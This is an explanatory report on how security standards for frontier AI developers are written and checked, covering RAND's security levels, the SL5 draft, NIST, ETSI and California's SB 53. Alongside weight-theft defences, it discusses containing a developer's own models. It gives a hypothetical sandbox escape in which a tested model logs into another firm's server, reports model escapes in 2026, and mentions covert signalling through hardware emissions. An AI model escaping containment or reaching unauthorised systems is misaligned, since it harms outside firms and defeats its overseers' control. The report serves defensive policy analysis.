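# Security standards for frontier AI developers: how they are written, how they are checked, and why they lag behind AI capability

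## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Security standards for these companies are written requirements for how they should protect their models, research and computers. Much of what they have to protect is the same as at any large software firm, and ordinary cybersecurity practice covers it. The models are an exception, because a thief can copy a finished model's files and run them elsewhere. A capable model can also write code and operate computers, so it could be a source of intrusions as well as a target.

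Governments, standards bodies, research institutes and developers have produced guidance for this situation, most of it voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These are published policies on how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

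### The assets

Most guidance starts with the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI-related threats, explains that the weights embody the computing power, processed data and algorithmic refinements that went into training, and that in some cases whoever acquires them can use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. A thief still needs chips to run the model, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, added that a thief can strip out the safety training done before release, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what. Developers keep weights mainly in data centres, though Thiergart noted that some copies still sat on researchers' laptops.

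Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Through such improvements, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A rival who obtained a year's worth of these improvements could therefore, on average, match a given result with roughly a third of the computing power.

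Weights sit in large files on known servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Insights can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees, and some fit into a few lines of code. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind it, so the RAND framework asks a developer to protect the weights first and then add further measures for the insights.

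Training code and training data are worth stealing for similar reasons, but tampering may be the larger worry. Someone who can alter the data can alter what the model learns, and the change may not be visible in the finished weights. Thiergart described covert sabotage that gradually degrades a model's performance and wastes the developer's time and resources before anyone notices. She expects the incentive for such attacks to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because a developer could then permanently lose its lead after a short delay. Whether or not this rather confident forecast is right, a developer has to protect the integrity of its models as well as their secrecy.

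The last asset is the environments in which a developer trains and tests models. These include computing clusters, the accounts and passwords that give access to them, and sandboxes, which are closed-off systems where a model can run commands without touching anything else. An intruder who controls a training cluster can often reach the weights, code and data on it. Unlike the other assets, these environments also separate an untested model from the rest of the world.

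### Two directions of threat

Theft and tampering can come from outsiders, such as criminals, competitors and intelligence services, or from insiders, such as employees, contractors and, in practice, any supplier with a working password. Attackers vary widely in skill and money, so RAND grades protection on a five-step scale by the strongest attacker it should stop. The usual defences are familiar from other industries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a list of baseline practices from an association of leading developers, includes encrypting stored weights, limiting each person's access to what their job requires, and requiring two administrators to work together on any critical operation.

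The opposite danger is that the developer's own model reaches systems it is not authorised to use. Measures to prevent this are called containment. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, but she doubted that any containment could hold a far-superhuman system indefinitely and saw it as a way to gain time. By 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of internal tests and into other companies' systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

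A defence against thieves may do little for containment. Suppose a developer called Larch has one finished model and is testing its successor. Larch encrypts the stored weights of both and keeps the keys on a separate system. An intruder then copies the storage drives. The copy is unreadable without the keys, so Larch has lost nothing of value.

The next day Larch tests the successor's hacking skills on a practice network. To run the model, Larch's servers must decrypt the weights and load them into the chips, so the running copy is already usable. The model produces text, a program executes that text as commands, and the results go back to the model for its next step. Now suppose the practice network has a forgotten internet connection, which an engineer once opened to download software. The model sends a command through it, finds a poorly secured server at another firm and logs in with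 a guessed password. Larch's encryption worked throughout, but it could not prevent the break-in because the model never needed the stored weights.

Different measures would have helped: blocking every outgoing connection that nobody has expressly approved, keeping real passwords out of the test machines, and having someone watch the traffic with the authority to stop the test. Some of these also protect against theft, since stolen weights usually have to leave over a network too. Encryption, in turn, would be of some use if a model tried to copy its own weights out of storage. But the overlap is only partial, and a developer can be well protected against theft and poorly protected against its own models, or the reverse. The Frontier Model Forum's baseline list, for example, gives advice on insider threats from the firm's personnel, but none of its recommendations deals specifically with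 a model that acts outside its limits. The Forum does present the list as a starting point and promises more detailed guidance.

### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although there were reports of other breaches at AI companies. Weight theft could still have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim who does notice may not disclose it. Other assets have been stolen. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

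The closest later case involves Fireworks AI, which is not a frontier developer but runs models for other firms. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the chronology in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), it disclosed a month later that the attacker had reached stored secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of customer accounts. Fireworks attributed the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, which suggests that the weights were not the main target. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports the theft of "AI-specific data" without mentioning weights, so it remains unclear whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them. The episode matters to frontier developers chiefly because it spread beyond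 Fireworks. Uber, a customer, says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and that Uber's own alerts never went off.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, apparently to capture conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The accusation has not been proven, and the complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with the recordings. If it is true, it fits the RAND account of how algorithmic insights leak, and encrypting the weights would not have prevented it.

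A rival can also obtain part of a model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation of the original model, whose weights never leave the developer's servers. None of these episodes is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights.

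### Rules, and ways of checking them

A best practice and a standard differ in who backs them and in what happens to a company that ignores them, though people in the field often use the terms interchangeably.

| Term | Who writes or issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Experts, companies or industry associations | No formal consequence |
| Standard | A standards body or public agency, through an agreed procedure | Nothing by itself, unless a contract or a law requires it |
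| Certificate | An outside body, after checking an organisation against a standard | No certificate, and perhaps the loss of customers who insist on one |
| Law | A legislature, often with a regulator that fills in the detail | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

A standard consists largely of controls, which are individual security measures, technical or organisational, that an assessor can check. Encrypting stored weights, for example, is best practice when the Frontier Model Forum recommends it, and becomes a control once a standard requires it. ISO 27001 is the best-known general standard for information security, and many companies are certified to it. The Forum recommends that developers draw on it and on SOC 2, a type of report in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls. Both apply to organisations of every sort, so a developer can satisfy them without anyone having asked whether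 its test environment could contain a model that is good at hacking.

Whether a company follows a rule is a separate matter from whether the rule exists, and there are several ways to find out:

- A self-assessment is the developer's own judgement of whether it meets a standard or its own framework.
- An independent audit is an outside party's check of the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, with access to non-public evidence; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the case for such audits of both safety and security at leading AI companies.
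- A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses before others do.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers who report security flaws.
- A test of a model's behaviour sets the model tasks and records what it does.

None of them can replace the others. At Larch, the office network could pass a penetration test while the forgotten connection in the sandbox remained in place. A behaviour test might show that the model is a skilled hacker, and Larch would then know how strong the sandbox should be, but not how strong it is.

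### What "lag" means

In this report, lag means the time from when a capability or threat appears until a matching requirement is written, adopted and verified, with each stage dated separately. Without such a definition, the common complaint that standards lag behind AI is too vague to test. Suppose that models first show a new hacking skill in January. A standards body publishes a control against it nine months later, the developer Larch puts the control in place five months after that, and an auditor confirms that it works after another six months. The lag is then nine months for writing, 14 for adoption and 20 for verification. Someone who looks only at the publication date will think the problem is solved 11 months before anyone outside Larch has grounds to believe it.

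The stages need not come in that order. A careful developer may adopt a measure long before a standard includes it, so protection is not always as late as the standard. The starting date for measuring the lag is also debatable. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed to a researcher who had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Fourteen months passed before OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a test environment, an event described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Counting from the demonstration instead of the incident adds more than a year to the lag. The earlier date is better for judging standards, because the people writing them already had a concrete example to work from.

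## Security levels: how much protection is enough

A developer's claim that its models are secure means little unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against. General cybersecurity frameworks mostly leave that choice to each organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argued that this is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money. It works less well when a theft could harm the public, because two companies can follow the same framework and end up with very different ideas of good security. Several developers had already promised stronger protection for more capable models but had not worked out the specific measures.

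RAND therefore proposed its five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, as a common measure of security. The level a developer needs depends on what its model can do and who would want it, and RAND left the choice of level to others.

### From attackers to levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and information security specialists from government. They first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and existing access behind an operation. Each security level corresponds to one class.

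| Level | Attacker it should stop | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less skill and money but start with access |
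| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Most have documented precedents. The rest are mainly AI-specific methods that experts thought likely to emerge, plus a few advanced techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

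Next, the experts scored how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means the chance is more than 80%. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only commonplace protection. An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if it falls well short of stealing them.

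Based on these scores, a countermeasure generally enters the scale at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Planting a trained agent among a company's job applicants, for example, scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defences against planted staff start at SL4. Bribery scores 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. The researchers then adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts, since measures interact and any of them can fail. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

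### One stored copy at four levels

Take Larch's finished model, and let its weights fill one terabyte, a realistic size for a frontier model in 2024.

At SL2, Larch keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them with 256-bit keys and stores the keys in a dedicated management system. Researchers may still copy the weights for their own work, as long as Larch blocks or finds any copy that breaks these rules. These measures should stop a hacker who gets hold of an employee's laptop. They protect much less against Larch's own staff, because the whole relevant development team has access. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks that remain at this level.

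At SL3, Larch moves the copies to a few centrally managed locations, on machines it shares with no other company. Even authorised staff can no longer read the files directly. They can use the model through software that the security team has reviewed, run their own code in an environment that releases very little data, or work in a closed room on a computer with no outside connection. At most 20 people can copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy. The experts disagreed about how far to cut access in general. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

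At SL4, Larch no longer relies on software to enforce these limits. The weights sit on physically separate equipment without cameras, speakers or Wi-Fi, and hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, restricts how fast data can leave. RAND's example is a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections. For Larch that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than most dial-up modems of the 1990s. A thief would need 20 years to extract the whole file. Everyone using that copy would also have to share about 260 words of plain text a second, which may be ample for a research team but is far too little for a public chatbot. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate users.

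At SL5, Larch has two options. It can keep the weights on a completely isolated network. At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network, on small storage devices and after several people have approved the removal. Or it can put the weights inside tamper-proof devices that run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no existing device that does this.

The monthly allowance shows how rough the figures are. For a one-terabyte model, it is twelve times the SL4 cap on live connections. RAND also advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of a model's bytes or less, because compressed or partial weights can still be useful. On that assumption, two months' allowance would be enough to steal Larch's model. Larch's protection at SL5 therefore depends much more on the people who review each removal than on the size of the allowance.

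### Protecting what people know

Algorithmic insights are harder to secure than weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to cover them, adding five parallel levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors. Most come from the earlier list, but six are new, including the risk from former employees.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 requires named compartments with lists of authorised people, and the company monitors what passes between them. At ISL4, cryptography separates the compartments, so that a foreign state's agent planted in one team cannot read the work of the others. Staff also face strict travel rules and checks when they leave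 secure workspaces. ISL5 allows nobody to belong to more than one of the top compartments, forbids remote work on the protected insights and includes on-site living quarters.

Such rules are a greater burden here than they are for weights, because AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the ISL5 rule on compartments is particularly hard to reconcile with combining ideas in this way. Their experts also disagreed about physical measures such as shielded rooms. Most of those from the intelligence community thought these measures essential for defending against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

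A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one compartment's secrets to an employee in another, so ISL4 rules out assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

A developer may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as security level 4 (SL4) for its weights and SL2 for its insights. A claim to be "at SL4" is therefore incomplete unless the developer says which assets it protects at that level.

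### Turning SL5 into a standard

RAND stressed that its lists were not a standard, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is working on both problems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft standard, version 0.1, written after consulting developers, government partners and data centre operators. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the task force's online project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, and on the default path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

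The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. The catalogue has to suit every kind of organisation, so many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. The overlay keeps the official text, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance for AI. This first version covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, so a company could meet all of it and still be far from SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and they plan to map these in later versions.

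The "Prevent Exfiltration" control shows what an overlay adds. The official text only requires an organisation to stop information from leaving and to test whether it can do so, while the overlay specifies a method. The most sensitive models sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that already has no connection to the outside world, and hardware limits how much data can flow out of each enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices the attempted theft, provided that the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs. The draft gives no figure for the limit, and the right threshold is still an open question. A tight limit may be easier to tolerate here than in RAND's scheme, because the Task Force mainly has in mind a developer whose models do AI research internally, with few outputs going to customers.

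Another control, dual authorisation, requires two approved people for critical operations on the weights or their encryption keys. Larch could split a key between two engineers so that neither can decrypt anything alone. A spy would then have to recruit both, or recruit one and deceive the other.

The draft requires links between sites to use two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would protect long-distance links against a state. The draft currently requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

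The chips are harder to protect because a running model is no longer encrypted. Confidential computing helps by decrypting data only inside a protected area of the hardware. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, there were still gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of these protections, and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks. Such requirements appear in the first version because developers have to raise them with chip makers before a design is final.

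Government help may matter most in vetting staff. A company can have employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances and can interview their referees, but it can use only sources that are legally open to private firms. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the strongest states, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. Government cooperation could also give developers access to stronger encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip suppliers, which are normally unavailable to companies without government contracts.

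### What it means to meet a level

The levels rest on judgement, because confirmed thefts of frontier weights are too rare to compare how often companies at SL2 and SL3 lose their models. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the researchers set the feasibility scores at what they call a "center of mass" rather than a strict average. This imprecision matters little for weaker attackers, because the experts largely agreed about them and about the contents of SL1 and SL2. For the strongest attackers, a middle score hides a basic disagreement. Some experts believed that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

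RAND still has a good reason to rely on expert judgement. Many of the national security specialists it consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a scale built only on published incidents would underestimate the strongest attackers. This doesn't justify treating the results as precise.

The feasibility scores apply to a single attempt, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a campaign of repeated attempts. An attack with a score of 1 counts as infeasible, yet it may have up to a 20% chance of success. If an attack works 10% of the time and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is only an illustration, because attempts on the same company are not really independent and the scores describe a poorly protected victim. But according to RAND, the most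 capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

A company can also complete every item on a list and still lose its weights. Larch might guard its official copy at SL4 but forget another on an old test server, where a thief could take it. The people who drew up the list will not know every attack method. A long checklist can even do harm if it draws a security team's attention away from its own company's weak points, as RAND acknowledges. Conversely, a company may skip a listed measure and get the same protection in another way.

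Verifying a claimed level therefore means checking both that the measures are in place and that they would stop the attacker in question. The second check gets harder as the levels rise. Ten skilled testers with a million dollars could imitate an OC3 attacker fairly well, but no company will spend a billion dollars to imitate an OC5 one. At SL5, confidence has to come mostly from the design and from whoever certifies it. In the current draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does the certifying, at least for the physical facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

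### A model that is already inside

RAND described its attackers in terms of staff, months and budgets, but AI makes those figures a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do. If AI tools let a hobbyist do the work of ten professionals, the hobbyist has the capability of an OC3 attacker on an OC1 budget. The levels would still make sense, because RAND defined the classes by comparable capability, but its examples of who belongs in which class would be out of date, and so would the 2024 scores. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially.

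A capable model inside the company fits the scale even less well. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because it assumed they had good access but far less expertise and money. A model that is good at hacking may have both the access and the expertise, and its target may not be the weights. The 2024 scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, whereas the models that got out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 reached other companies' systems. Larch's 13-kilobit cap would delay the theft of weights for years, but a command to log in to another firm's server would pass through it in a fraction of a second.

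Some of the measures would also help prevent a model from escaping. The complete isolation required at SL5 would have ruled out the forgotten internet connection in Larch's practice network. At SL4, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected system that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside server, which is close to a rehearsal of a model's escape.

Like Thiergart in 2025, the SL5 draft counts misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, as insider threats. Thiergart and colleagues consider that an advanced model might signal to the outside through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. They think the defences against misaligned models overlap substantially with those against states, but version 0.1 of the draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. The draft also allows models to write and run research experiments outside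 the Weight Enclaves, using code that humans have not fully reviewed. This makes sense for protecting the weights, because those machines do not hold them. Containment, however, then depends heavily on the environments in which the experiments run, which the draft describes only as confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges.

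## Who writes the standards, and how a recommendation becomes a requirement

RAND's lists and the SL5 draft set out what strong protection would involve, but no developer has to follow them. A recommendation gains force only when someone with authority or bargaining power adopts it, such as a standards body, a large customer or a legislature. The wording usually changes in the process, because each adopter consults different people and has a different range of companies in mind.

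One way to compare them is to ask who could have required Larch to block the forgotten internet connection in its practice network before testing a model with hacking skills, and who would have checked.

### Developers writing for developers

The Frontier Model Forum compiled its baseline list from its member firms' published documents and from discussions with their security experts. It promises to include the views of outside specialists "where possible". The list is not binding, and the Forum says the recommendations may not apply to every firm in every situation.

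People who run training clusters know best how to protect them, which is a good reason to let them write the first draft. But the Forum set out to record consensus and describe how firms currently approach security, so its list contains what members already accept. Even a very useful measure would presumably have trouble getting in if one large member considered it too expensive.

The Forum recommends more outside checks than some laws require. It calls for independent audits of security practices even where they aren't mandatory, and for independent reviews that look for signs that an intruder has already got in. Larch could ignore both recommendations without breaking any rule.

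### The government catalogue

Much of the field builds on guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 describes results that an organisation should achieve, such as monitoring its networks for signs of attack. SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the SL5 draft, lists specific controls for achieving them. One control, which has been in the catalogue for more than a decade, is to deny network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. Larch needed this control, but the catalogue is general, so Larch would have had to work out that it matters for a sandbox with an AI model inside.

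NIST is now adapting both documents to AI. It has published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework's results to AI, and participants discussed the profile at a workshop in January 2026. NIST also plans a series of overlays for the catalogue. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five: one for language models, one for predictive AI, two for AI agents and one for AI developers. The title contains "super intelligence" only because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

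The overlays are behind schedule. NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 13 February. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed no public draft. The outline also covered predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, rather than the developers of frontier models. The SL5 Task Force, meanwhile, has reached version 0.1 of its own overlay.

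Wide consultation probably accounts for some of the delay. NIST takes comments by email, at workshops and in an online chat group open to anyone. On 14 May 2026 it gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how to handle AI incidents, and it announced the resulting report in early November. That report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), mostly identifies future work, such as updating NIST's general guide to incident response. NIST can also act faster. In October, about three months after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, it joined two security agencies, NSA and CISA, in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing.

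Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, but NIST tells other organisations that they may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A private company usually becomes bound by such standards through a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, points out that the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory, and expects it to consider the new AI guidance when it writes its own AI security requirement. If Larch wanted defence work, it might then have to accept controls that no legislature had debated. A RAND study of compliance extends this idea to a government programme that would authorise AI developers for federal use. Such a programme would give the government little leverage over a developer that does not need it as a customer.

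### From a British code to a European standard

The UK's rules on AI security show how a voluntary text becomes a formal standard. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, published guidelines that 19 international partners endorsed. The government then drafted a code that built on these guidelines and asked for public comment. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The plan included submitting the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies as well as public authorities.

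| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | The UK government consults on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the voluntary code |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI announces a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| September 2025 | ETSI issues a draft European Standard |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts the European Standard, EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards |

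The substance changed little between these stages. Cadzow, presenting ETSI's work programme, described the specification as based on the UK's public consultation. ETSI (2025) kept the code's 13 principles and divided them into 72 more detailed provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, also traces the European Standard to the British code and the 2023 guidelines.

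The authority behind the text changed. ETSI can issue a technical specification on its own, but national standards organisations had to approve the European Standard by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. This stage also gave the public another chance to comment. In Slovenia, whose national catalogue includes ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), the public enquiry closed on 30 November 2025. ETSI adopted the final version eight days later, so there can't have been much time to revise it.

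ETSI adopted the standard almost 19 months after the UK consultation began, and the deadline for national bodies to endorse it came more than 28 months after that same start. This is fast, since an ISO standard usually takes about three years. But the text that national bodies had to endorse by September 2026 was based largely on what people had told the UK government in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's models broke out.

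The text's age matters more because it does not require strong protection. It is a baseline for any organisation that creates or adapts an AI system, from a two-person start-up to a frontier developer, which limits how strict it can be. Only one provision of the UK code covers the secrecy of model weights. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". The code does not define "proportionate", so Larch could claim to comply at either SL2 or SL4.

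The code comes closer to addressing Larch's problem by requiring dedicated development environments, kept separate by technical controls. An assessor could reasonably have failed the practice network on that ground. However, the government's only stated reason for the rule is to keep non-public training data in its intended environment, so another assessor might have checked only the data. The duty to test security applies to models that a company releases to others, not to those still in development. Companies "should" use independent security testers, but the code defines "should" as a recommendation.

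Formal standards also cite companies' own policies, at least as background reading. The references in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) include documents from Google, Amazon, Cisco and Nvidia, and the 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University, compares risk management standards with developers' safety frameworks. The standards offer terms and methods that industries such as aviation have tested over many years, but the AI versions predate general-purpose models and are updated less often than developers' frameworks. ETSI's text is newer and expressly covers generative AI, but it too will become outdated unless ETSI revises it often.

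ETSI's European Standard remains voluntary. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess a system against it, so a customer could ask a supplier for evidence of compliance. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry lists no associated directive or regulation, so following the standard does not in itself prove compliance with any EU law.

### Best practice before standards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wants to lay the groundwork for later standards. In March 2025 its director warned against expecting mature standards soon, because developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.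 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) three weeks later.

In this post of 12 October, AISI acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It is particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The practices and controls it considers most urgent respond to this change, so Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the post as guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. The UK code's duty to test applies only to released models, so it would not have covered Larch's successor model, which did its damage before anyone had decided whether to release it.

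AISI plans to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and does not seek to mandate anything. Starting with practice lets engineers try a measure and discard it before a standards body fixes the wording, but it is slow. If AISI had begun a public consultation on the day of its post and the process had moved at the pace of the 2024 code, ETSI would adopt the resulting standard in about May 2028. Until then, the practices would protect only the developers that chose to adopt them.

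AISI has the expertise for this work. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But they point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. That gives AISI a reason not to press for measures that developers would strongly resist, although the post gives no sign that it has held back.

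### California: a duty to keep one's own promises

Legislation can move faster than standardisation. California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It probably helped that the law leaves nearly all the technical content to the companies. In a press release from the California Senate, the office of the bill's author said the law "codifies" voluntary commitments on testing and security that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

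The law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a frontier safety framework. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the topics the framework must address. The main one for security is how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. That item doesn't cover algorithmic insights. The developer must also describe its approach to national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This gives ETSI's standard and the Forum's list a little legal relevance, though the developer doesn't have to adopt any particular standard or practice.

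SB 53 requires a security policy but does not set a level of security. If Larch publishes a framework promising roughly SL2 protection and delivers it, Larch complies. A competitor that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 is better protected than Larch, yet may face civil penalties for breaking its own framework. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to make weaker or vaguer promises.

The public may not see much of what a developer has promised. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Removing them is sensible, since a detailed network plan would help an attacker, but it makes security one of the hardest parts of a framework to judge from outside.

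SB 53 does not require an outside check of a developer's security. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Large developers must also disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but they could comply by reporting that none were. Evaluators who did take part might have tested only the model's behaviour and not examined the servers.

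The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California Assembly analysis, these include unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied Larch's weights and nobody was hurt, Larch would not have to report the theft on that ground.

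The most detailed study of how to put the law into effect is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The paper proposes trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It describes SB 53 as a first attempt at this approach. New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks.

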